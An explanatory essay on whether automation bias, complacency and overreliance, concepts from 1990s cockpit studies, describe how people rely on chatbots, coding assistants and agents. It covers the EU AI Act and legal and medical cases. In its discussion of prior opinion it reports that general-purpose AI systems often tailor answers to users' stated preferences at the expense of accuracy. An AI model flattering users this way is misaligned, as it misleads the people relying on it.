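# Whether automation bias and complacency describe how people rely on generative AI

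## What automation bias, complacency and overreliance were defined to describe

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than the situation warrants, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Psychologists developed both ideas in the 1990s, largely by studying pilots, and students acting as pilots, at simulated cockpit displays. Overreliance is a looser term that usually means accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision one should have kept.

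Researchers now apply all three terms to generative AI, which includes chatbots, coding assistants and other systems that produce text, program code or sequences of actions on request. The older aids were much simpler. They raised an alarm or displayed one recommendation, and a person either acted on it or did not. Whether the terms also fit generative AI depends on how much their definitions rely on that simplicity.

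### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from research in the 1990s by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation Bias* (1998), a simulator study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for two kinds of error people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an omission error, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong output, either despite contrary evidence or without checking other evidence.

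This wording links a way of deciding to a kind of mistake, but people can decide that way without making the mistake. A pilot who shuts down an engine because of one message, without checking the other instruments, takes the same shortcut whether or not the engine is on fire, but makes an error only if the message is false. Experimenters therefore plant faults in the aid and leave the correct readings elsewhere on the display, so that the shortcut produces errors they can count.

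In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an automated aid with a control group that had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in full. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a computer running a simplified flight task. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

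Each participant faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid displayed nothing for six of them, although the instruments showed that action was needed. For another six, it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for the unaided group. The aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%).

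The 65% is a share of opportunities, not of people. Of the participants, 23% followed all six wrong directives and one person followed none. The 65% also has no control figure to compare it with, because the control group never saw the directives. The omission figure is stronger evidence because it compares the two groups on identical events. The scoring was also lenient, since any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

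Over the whole session, though, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, unaided participants outperformed aided ones, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. So a finding of automation bias does not show that people would be better off without the aid. People can also show the bias without overestimating the aid. Participants relied on it even though they guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

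Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described a related trial in which professional pilots did no better. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alert display showed a false engine fire alert. The pilots had been told beforehand that five other indicators would accompany a real fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, yet afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the rule but did not apply it, which is much of the reason for calling this a bias rather than a gap in knowledge.

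The two kinds of error may not have a single cause. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Teaching participants about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 out of six, under ordinary instructions, to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every directive.

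*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of commission error: weak automation bias, when a person never looks at the contradicting evidence, and strong automation bias, when the person has looked at it and follows the aid anyway. As an example of the strong form, it cites an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the expert gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. To the objection that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate might reasonably defer, Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who defers to a scoring system despite knowing that its data underrepresent applicants like the one in front of him. They argue that his low confidence in his own view does not excuse him. That seems right,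 but it is less clear that the same argument applies to the pathologists, since the experiment did not control for how confident they were.

### Complacency

Automation complacency can occur even when the system makes no recommendation. The term describes a lapse in monitoring during supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that that lapse harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For others,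 the percentage switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose routine had variable reliability.

When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference. The complacency seen in this experiment therefore depends on how people divide attention among competing tasks once one of them seems to need no supervision, which makes it hard to see as a general laziness around machines.

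The definition also contains a judgement about how much monitoring would have been enough. A pilot with three tasks cannot watch one gauge continuously and will occasionally miss a fault even when checking it at sensible intervals, so one missed failure does not establish complacency. Researchers usually compare how well people detect faults under different patterns of automation reliability, as in the 1993 study, or compare detection under automation with detection of the same faults under manual control.

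*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both lines of research and concluded that the two concepts overlap and that attention is central to both. It found complacency in novices and experts alike, and simple practice did not remove it. The overlap is clearest in omission errors. A student who misses a red gauge because no message appeared has relied on the aid to decide whether anything is wrong, which is automation bias, and has stopped watching the gauge, which is complacency. The overlap is least clear in commission errors of the strong kind, because the person did look at the gauges.

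### Misuse, disuse and overreliance

Overreliance entered this literature as the broader category. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed three categories for problems in how people use and deploy automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard to the effect on the human's job.

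*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and most later work keeps this distinction. An operator may trust an automated controller and still not use it, because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Appropriate reliance usually means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Trust that matches what the system can do makes appropriate reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

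Definitions written for AI follow the same pattern. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) reports that researchers commonly define overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. A programmer who accepts generated code containing a security hole has overrelied under this definition, regardless of what they were thinking.

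Complacency concerns how people monitor a system, automation bias concerns how they reach a decision, and overreliance concerns how their actions compare with a standard. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. If the officers checked the system less often than they should have, that was complacency. If an officer choosing a heading used the displayed position as a substitute for other signs of where the ship was, that was automation bias. Either way, it was overreliance, because they kept acting on a position that was wrong.

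Later usage often merges automation bias, complacency and overreliance. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. That definition leaves out why people over-rely. A study can show that people accepted many wrong answers without showing whether they skipped the evidence, weighed it badly or had none.

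### Five shared assumptions

The classic experiments give clear numbers because of five features of their test situations. The definitions depend on the same features, which are mostly left unstated.

The output is a discrete signal or recommendation. In the 1999 study, the monitoring aid either displayed a message or did not, and the participant either pressed the button or did not, so the experimenters could score every event. Lee and See acknowledged that reliance is often graded and that treating it as switching automation on or off was a simplification, but they kept it because it made misuse and disuse easier to discuss.

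There is also a ground truth, an agreed standard for the right answer that doesn't depend on the person or the aid. In the experiments, the gauge was either in the red zone or not, and the experimenters knew in advance which of the aid's messages were false because they had scheduled the events.

Independent evidence is at hand and easy to consult. In the flight task, it was in another quarter of the same screen. Jovchevski and colleagues treat access to such evidence as part of the concept of automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may be biased, but one who has no contradicting evidence available is not. Evidence counts as available if someone with the expertise of the role could recognise the contradiction by making the proper effort. Evidence that would take the operator unreasonable time or effort to reach does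 not count. The concept therefore applies only when finding out whether an output is good enough to use takes a reasonable amount of time, effort and skill.

The aid's instruction to press a button includes no reasons. When a participant follows it despite contrary gauge readings, its content can't plausibly have persuaded them, so the experimenter can attribute the error to the source of the message or to a failure to check the gauges.

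Finally, the person has a distinct role as monitor or decider. The aid advises and the person acts, so researchers can separate their contributions and compare the result with that of a person working alone. Much recent research on AI advice keeps this arrangement and calls it the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Some of these studies record the judge's answer before and after the advice, because a judge who agrees with the AI may already have held the same view.

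### Generated text, code and agent actions

Most generative AI used for text and code is built on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and compose responses piece by piece. If a user asks one to explain a lease, it may return several paragraphs in which the summary is accurate, one clause is misread and the advice is debatable. The user can accept the argument and reject the recommendation, or the reverse, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures cannot score either case. For a question about a relationship or a career, there may be no benchmark at all. The evidence needed to check the answer is generally outside the conversation, and the user may have asked because it was hard to find or understand. The response also gives reasons, and often citations, in a confident tone. The roles of user and model can blur too, because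 over several rounds of prompting and revision the model's phrasing can shape the user's next question.

The original definitions fit some generated text. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a brief citing six court cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have looked up whether each case existed.

Code comes closer to the classic conditions in one respect, since a programmer can run it. A failed test is independent evidence, and a test takes little effort to run once it exists. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and code that passes them all may still contain a security flaw that takes an experienced reader an hour to find. Programmers also seldom accept or reject the output as a whole. They may keep one generated function, rewrite half of another and ask for a third version, with the model's own comments explaining why each piece should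 work. By the end, they have helped write the program as much as they have evaluated it.

Agents depart from the older pattern in another way, because the user has to assess a chain of actions. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, using websites or sending messages. The user states a goal, may approve a plan or individual steps, and receives a trace, which is the agent's record of its steps, reasons and results. An early mistake alters everything after it, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The user has to check both whether the agent reached the goal and whether it changed anything it should have left alone. The trace is the most convenient evidence, but the agent produces it, so an independent check means opening the files, accounts or outgoing messages themselves. A user who sets a goal, watches the steps and can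 interrupt is doing supervisory control, much as a pilot does with cockpit automation, but one who starts the agent, leaves and comes back to read the result is no longer monitoring it.

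## Whether findings from trained operators carry over to generative AI users

Several assumptions behind the classic experiments don't hold for generative AI, but people may still rely on it in much the same way. Some researchers attribute the errors seen in those experiments to a general habit of saving effort, so they expect generative AI users to make similar ones. Others doubt that the results apply to someone using a chatbot at home or in an office, because the experiments studied people who had learned one narrow task.

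### The argument for continuity

One reason to expect the findings to carry over is that people may avoid mental effort when they can, which psychologists call the "cognitive miser" hypothesis. Checking an automated aid takes effort, and when the aid is usually right, skipping the check usually does no harm. Generative AI is usually right on many everyday tasks, and checking it often takes more work than glancing at a gauge. If so, people would check it too little and miss some of its mistakes, as pilots and students did in the simulators.

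Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. In *Human, all too human*, Carnat (2024) argues that a purely technical fix for hallucinations could make overreliance worse. We would expect this on the effort-saving account, because users who encounter fewer errors have less reason to look for the rest.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the change in people's jobs. Its title recalls "ironies of automation", psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 phrase for how automation can leave operators with a harder job. Users of generative AI have moved from producing work to evaluating it, often with little context, much as operators moved from controlling a process to supervising it. The comparison suits a programmer who used to write the code she now reviews, but it is weaker for someone who has never written code, because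 he hasn't made that move.

The most prominent statement of the view that findings from trained operators carry over to generative AI users is in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI risks that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Under the heading "Automation bias persists with new AI tools", the report cites older studies of aviation and monitoring, studies of AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and an annotation experiment in which people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

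Some of this evidence does not fully support the heading. In the one chatbot study that the passage describes, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. This shows an effect on opinion, but it does not show anyone following a wrong output or discounting contradictory information, which is how Bengio and colleagues define automation bias. They report that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, but the best-established findings still concern systems that issue an alert, a label or a score.

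The review by Romeo and Conti covers 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. In one of them, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each drop may reflect the loss of useful help, since these figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with none. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

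The review lists diagnostic software, risk scores, alerts and recommendations among the aids in its 35 experiments, but no language models. It excluded conference papers and preprints, where much of the research on new AI tools first appears. The review is therefore good evidence that automation bias extends from cockpit aids to AI systems that classify and recommend, but applying that finding to generated text requires a further inference.

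Three of the studies also complicate the premise about effort, because they found no automation bias and people in each tended to accept advice that matched what they already believed. In one, on whether to renew teachers' contracts, participants were more inclined to follow a recommendation when it fitted an ethnic stereotype. Romeo and Conti reply that this can't explain why radiologists in another study relied on AI advice even though they rated it as poor. Both patterns may well be real, in which case a user's prior opinion matters as well as the effort of checking. Unlike a cockpit alarm, generative AI can adapt its answers to that opinion. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose systems often give answers that reflect a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy.

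### The argument from untrained users and unrestricted tasks

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue against assuming that findings from trained operators carry over to generative AI users. They start from a 2000 model by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which divides the work that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The aid in Skitka's flight task, for example, left the last stage to the participant.

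Pak and colleagues argue that generative AI automates all four stages at once. If a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept her deposit, the chatbot may look up the rules, apply them to her case, decide that she should demand repayment and write the letter. Pak and colleagues call the last stage "action specification", which fits here because the tenant still has to send the letter, although an agent with access to her email could send it for her.

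Some uses of generative AI don't automate all four stages. Someone who pastes in a report and asks for a summary has already gathered the information and may make the decision herself. Automation of all four stages also predates generative AI, since an aircraft that lands automatically reads its instruments, works out its position, chooses a correction and moves the controls. Generative AI is new in doing this for almost any subject and for people with no training in the tool.

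Training and subject matter are important to the argument because of what researchers call the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that bigger trees fall harder. More automation tends to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but worsen performance when it fails. People who have done little of the work are less practiced and understand the situation less well when they have to take over. If the pattern held everywhere, generative AI should produce some of the worst failures, because it takes over so much of the work.

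Pak and colleagues argue that this prediction goes beyond the evidence, because researchers established the classical effects only in trained operators working within bounded domains. Generative AI serves untrained users across unrestricted domains. They conclude that the effects might persist, intensify or change into something else, and that only new experiments can show which. Their argument gives no reason to think that chatbot users are safe from the errors seen in trained operators.

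The claim that the findings come from trained operators is too strong if "trained" means professional. Skitka's main experiment used undergraduates, and some participants in the studies Romeo and Conti reviewed were online workers. The claim is more defensible if "trained" means that participants had learned the task. Skitka's students knew which instruments to trust, whereas a person asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness may not know where to find a reliable way to check the answer.

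Generative AI users may be more vulnerable to automation bias than trained operators because they lack training. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most protective factor against the bias. The effect of knowledge about AI seems less straightforward. In an experiment in which 9,000 people identified aircraft with AI advice, those who knew least about AI tended to resist the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to appropriate reliance. A population of untrained users could therefore include many people who rely too little on AI as well as many who rely too much.

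Lack of training also affects whether overreliance counts as automation bias. A lawyer who accepts a chatbot's invented court case has skipped a check that her job requires and that she knows how to make. A tenant who accepts the same case may not know that legal databases exist. Both have overrelied, but Jovchevski and colleagues' test for automation bias depends on the expertise that belongs to the person's role, and it is hard to say what expertise belongs to the role of chatbot user. The general public could therefore overrely more than trained operators do, with a smaller share of their errors being clear cases of automation bias.

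The restriction to bounded domains is the stronger half of the argument. Users can roughly learn the single success rate of an aid that monitors a few gauges, but a chatbot's success rate varies with the kind of request. One small study in Romeo and Conti's review found that people carry trust learned with one AI system over to others. If they also carry trust from one task to another, a hundred good email drafts could make a user too confident in a chatbot's answer to a tax question, a mistake with no counterpart in the original experiments.

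### A test of how people respond to errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether some findings about older tools hold for a generative one. They focused on the "jagged frontier", the tendency of AI systems to succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy. Earlier studies had found that people think less of a predictive model when it fails on easy tasks. The experimenters expected such errors to put people off using a generative tool as well.

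In one study, 577 adults in the United States each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, depending on the group. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for half of the groups and on the most complex for the other half. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one, writing the prompt themselves. A successful diagram earned them $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the attempt is worth.

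The table compares the average bids with what an attempt would be worth to someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate just shown.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of an attempt at that success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures led to lower bids, as with older tools, and both drops were statistically significant. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams mattered much less. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, against $0.25 for hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a gap of about five cents, so a smaller effect remains possible. A follow-up analysis did find a clear difference among people who seldom read or watch anything about AI, who bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than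 after five on hard ones.

Bids were below the benchmark in every group, and furthest below it for the most reliable tool. If anything, this suggests that people relied on the tools too little. The benchmark is rough, though, since people may also bid low because they dislike risking money or doubt their ability to write a good prompt.

The result supports the view that generative AI users, like trained operators, use a tool less after watching it fail, but it has little bearing on automation bias or complacency. Participants decided whether to pay for the tool before seeing its output, so they could not accept a wrong diagram or overlook a fault in one. The demonstration also made every failure obvious, whereas the harmful errors in a long report or program are usually the ones that nobody points out. Although the participants were members of the public, the task was as narrow as a simulator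 exercise. Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear how far research on conventional algorithms extends to modern AI use.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The question has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act refers to automation bias. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must supply it in a way that, among other things, enables human overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a provider must do is open to argument.

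This wording uses the same name for automation bias in its original sense ("automatically relying") and for overreliance. An overseer who approves a correct output without reading it has relied on it automatically but has not overrelied on it.

The duty covers only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices also counts as high-risk. A language model built into software for screening job applicants would normally be covered, but a chatbot that helps someone write a birthday speech is not.

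As of December 2026 the duty does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A broader duty on AI literacy already applies to providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under the same regulation, both must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

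Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat Article 14 as requiring only a printed notice. They argue that a notice isn't enough, because the article requires effective oversight. The evidence on warnings is mixed. In a hiring experiment covered in Romeo and Conti's review, people checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when told that it could make errors, but stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. In Skitka's follow-up study, teaching people about errors of omission and commission reduced only errors of commission. Laux and Ruschemeier note that overseers who are warned may also learn to reject good advice, a risk that Article 14 doesn't mention.

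They also identify a gap in the exemption from the high-risk category. A system used in a listed area can be exempt if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The exemption therefore relies on human review, which automation bias can weaken, but the duty to make reviewers aware of that bias does not apply to exempt systems.

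Open-ended text makes the duty harder to fulfil. Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to summarise 40 job applications. If the system gave each applicant a score, the provider could tell her to compare the score with the application. With a summary, she needs to know that it can omit an applicant's best qualification even if every sentence is accurate, and that she can find the omission only by reading the application. She would not learn where to look from a general warning about over-reliance. Links from each sentence to its source would help her catch invented facts, but not omissions, because the links cover only what the summary includes.

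Proving a breach would also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely establishes a bias, and suggest that experts could examine records such as the times of overseers' decisions. If the recruiter approved a long summary after four seconds, she clearly did not read it, but even if she took ten minutes, she may have read the summary carefully without ever opening the application.

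Under a more demanding reading of Article 14, organisations would have to test their overseers. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an employer periodically checks whether staff rely too much on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing oversight arrangements experimentally could be the gold standard, though an expensive one. An employer could plant a false employment date in a summary and see whether the recruiter catches it. Scoring her response to a summary that overemphasises a career break would be much harder, because competent recruiters might disagree about whether it does.

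## Omission and commission errors in generated text and code

If a recruiter relies on a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification, her mistake could be classed as either an omission error or a commission error. She missed the qualification because the system left it out, but she also acted on a misleading summary without opening the application.

Omission and commission errors could not be confused in Skitka's flight task, because the experimenters had planted missing alerts and wrong directives as separate faults. Generated text has no such separation. Four cases show how well the categories still apply: a court filing with invented citations, a drafted reply to a patient with one wrong instruction, a clinical summary that leaves out a drug allergy, and a code patch that works but lacks a permission check.

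### Two meanings of "omission"

People who evaluate generative AI often use "omission" to mean that the model left out something it should have included. In automation research, an omission error is a mistake by the person using the aid.

An omission in generated text and an omission error by its reader can each occur without the other. If a model leaves an allergy out of a summary and the doctor finds it in the patient's record, the text has an omission but the doctor has made no error. If the model writes "no known allergies" for a patient who has one, the text contains a false statement and no omission, but the doctor may still make an omission error by failing to ask about allergies.

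An omission error also requires that the person missed the problem because the aid did not flag it. Courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to a June 2026 ABA Journal report quoted by Currier (2026). Those lawyers made an omission error only if they were counting on a tool to find the fake citations. Skitka used a control group without the aid to establish the cause. Without such a comparison, a missed problem may be due to ordinary inattention.

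### Invented citations

A lawyer who files a brief citing a case that a chatbot invented has made a clear commission error. The chatbot's output contained a definite claim that a legal database would have shown to be false.

The brief with six invented cases that Ibrahim and colleagues mention came from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. According to Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith. Automation bias could explain the original brief, but it is a poor explanation for what the judge called "acts of conscious avoidance". A fake citation in a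 filing is therefore not enough to tell why someone relied on a wrong output.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The total was about 712 in late December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared. Growth has since slowed. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to the time of Robert's article. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

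These are counts of court decisions, and in nearly all of them the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database does not include fake citations that nobody noticed. There is also no count of all filings prepared with AI, so the figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Some of the decisions involve people who represented themselves and may not have known how to check a citation.

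The database is even less informative about omission errors. Charlotin labels material as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and fabricated citations are the most common type, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). These labels all describe material that a filing contained, so the count can only cover commission errors. If a chatbot leaves out the one precedent that defeats a lawyer's argument and she doesn't look for it, her client may lose the case because of it, but the brief contains no false citation for a court to discover.

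Research on scientific papers also fails to measure omissions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 of the citations made in 2025 were hallucinated. An audit on that scale is possible because researchers can check whether each cited work exists. Nobody could run the same audit for references that language models left out, since there is no list of what each paper should have cited.

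### A wrong instruction in a drafted reply

Suppose a patient writes to her doctor to ask about her blood-pressure tablets. An AI tool drafts a reply that is accurate except that it tells her to take two tablets a day when her prescription says one. The doctor rewrites the greeting and sends it. This is a commission error, because the instruction was wrong and the prescription contradicted it. It is less clear-cut than pressing a button in a simulator, because the doctor changed part of the draft and accepted the rest, most of which was right.

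Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of task with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of these, and only one addressed all four.

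Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance.

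PcMED Project classifies the errors in the drafts as "factual errors or harmful omissions", but for the physicians it measured only whether the message they sent still contained the problem. Sending the outdated vaccination advice was a commission error. The ketoacidosis draft is harder to classify. It left out a warning, and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to add one, so they seem to have made an omission error. But they also made a commission error, because they passed on the draft's wrong explanation even though the parent's message, which they had in front of them, described symptoms that pointed to a different cause.

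Every physician in the simulation worked from a draft, so it could not establish that the emergencies produced omission errors. A busy doctor writing her own reply might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The lack of a comparison group matters much less for the misspelt medication, because the draft already contained the mistake. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Missing warnings were about as hard to catch as wrong facts here, though four drafts and 20 physicians are too few to settle the matter.

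Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. This is plausible, since complacency usually develops that way, but they did not test it by varying the proportion of faulty drafts. The miss rate also may not carry over to real clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a live records system in which clinicians used only 17.5% of the drafts at first, and sent 2.6% with little or no editing. That study covered an early deployment of an older model, but clinicians who can ignore a draft still have a protection that the simulation removed.

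*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. The other half, the comparison group, saw the original recommendations.

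Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed ones averaged 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the difference between the group averages.

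Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the errors in the advice lowered the scores. The control group had correct advice instead of none, so the result doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. It also doesn't separate omission errors from commission errors. The main score combined the list of conditions the physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. A physician would lose marks for adopting a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT or for overlooking a condition because ChatGPT hadn't listed it. The result for first-choice diagnoses comes closer to measuring commission errors, but a physician can also choose wrongly because ChatGPT never listed the right diagnosis. Omission errors may well have contributed to the gap, but the scores can't show how much.

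### A missing drug allergy

A doctor asks an AI tool to summarise the long record of a patient with a chest infection. The record notes a serious allergy to penicillin, but the summary leaves it out. The doctor reads the summary, doesn't open the record, and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

Her mistake meets the definition of an omission error because she failed to act on a problem that the aid did not flag. It also meets the definition of a commission error because she followed a wrong output, a summary that lacked something essential for prescribing, without checking the record that would have corrected it. Using a summary can satisfy both definitions at once because a summary is a single output that includes some facts and leaves out others.

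Small changes in wording can also move the case from one category to the other, as the table shows.

| What the summary contains | Defect in the text | How a researcher would probably score the doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about allergies | Missing fact | Omission or commission |
| The heading "Allergies" with a blank below it | Missing fact with a visible gap | Omission |
| "Allergies: none" | False statement | Commission |

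In each case, the doctor may read the summary and prescribe the drug without opening the record. A researcher could settle the ambiguous case with a rule, such as counting a commission error only when the output contains a false statement or a wrong recommendation. The scores would then be consistent, but they would mostly reflect how the model phrased its output rather than how the doctor reached her decision.

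How the allergy case is classified also matters in practice, because the training in Skitka's follow-up study reduced only commission errors. That result suggests that similar training might help the doctor if the mistake is a commission error, but won't if it is an omission error.

A more basic objection to using the omission category for text is that leaving something out of a text has no fixed meaning, whereas an alarm's silence has one. In Skitka's experiment, a blank panel meant that nothing on a known list of gauges and markers needed attention, which could be false. No such list specifies what a summary should mention. The summary of the patient's record also leaves out that she had her tonsils removed as a child, and the doctor would be wrong to conclude from this that she still has them. The lack of a list also makes errors hard to count. Skitka could count misses against a fixed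 number of unannounced events, but a one-page summary of a 300-page record leaves out nearly everything, and most of those omissions are appropriate.

This argument is right that there is no fixed list, but it goes too far if it implies that readers can infer nothing from silence. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing the philosopher Paul Grice, point out that people in conversation often draw inferences from what is not said. If a colleague briefed the doctor before she chose an antibiotic and didn't mention allergies, she could reasonably infer that there were none to worry about. She may make the same inference from the AI's summary, although the model may leave out things she would consider worth mentioning.

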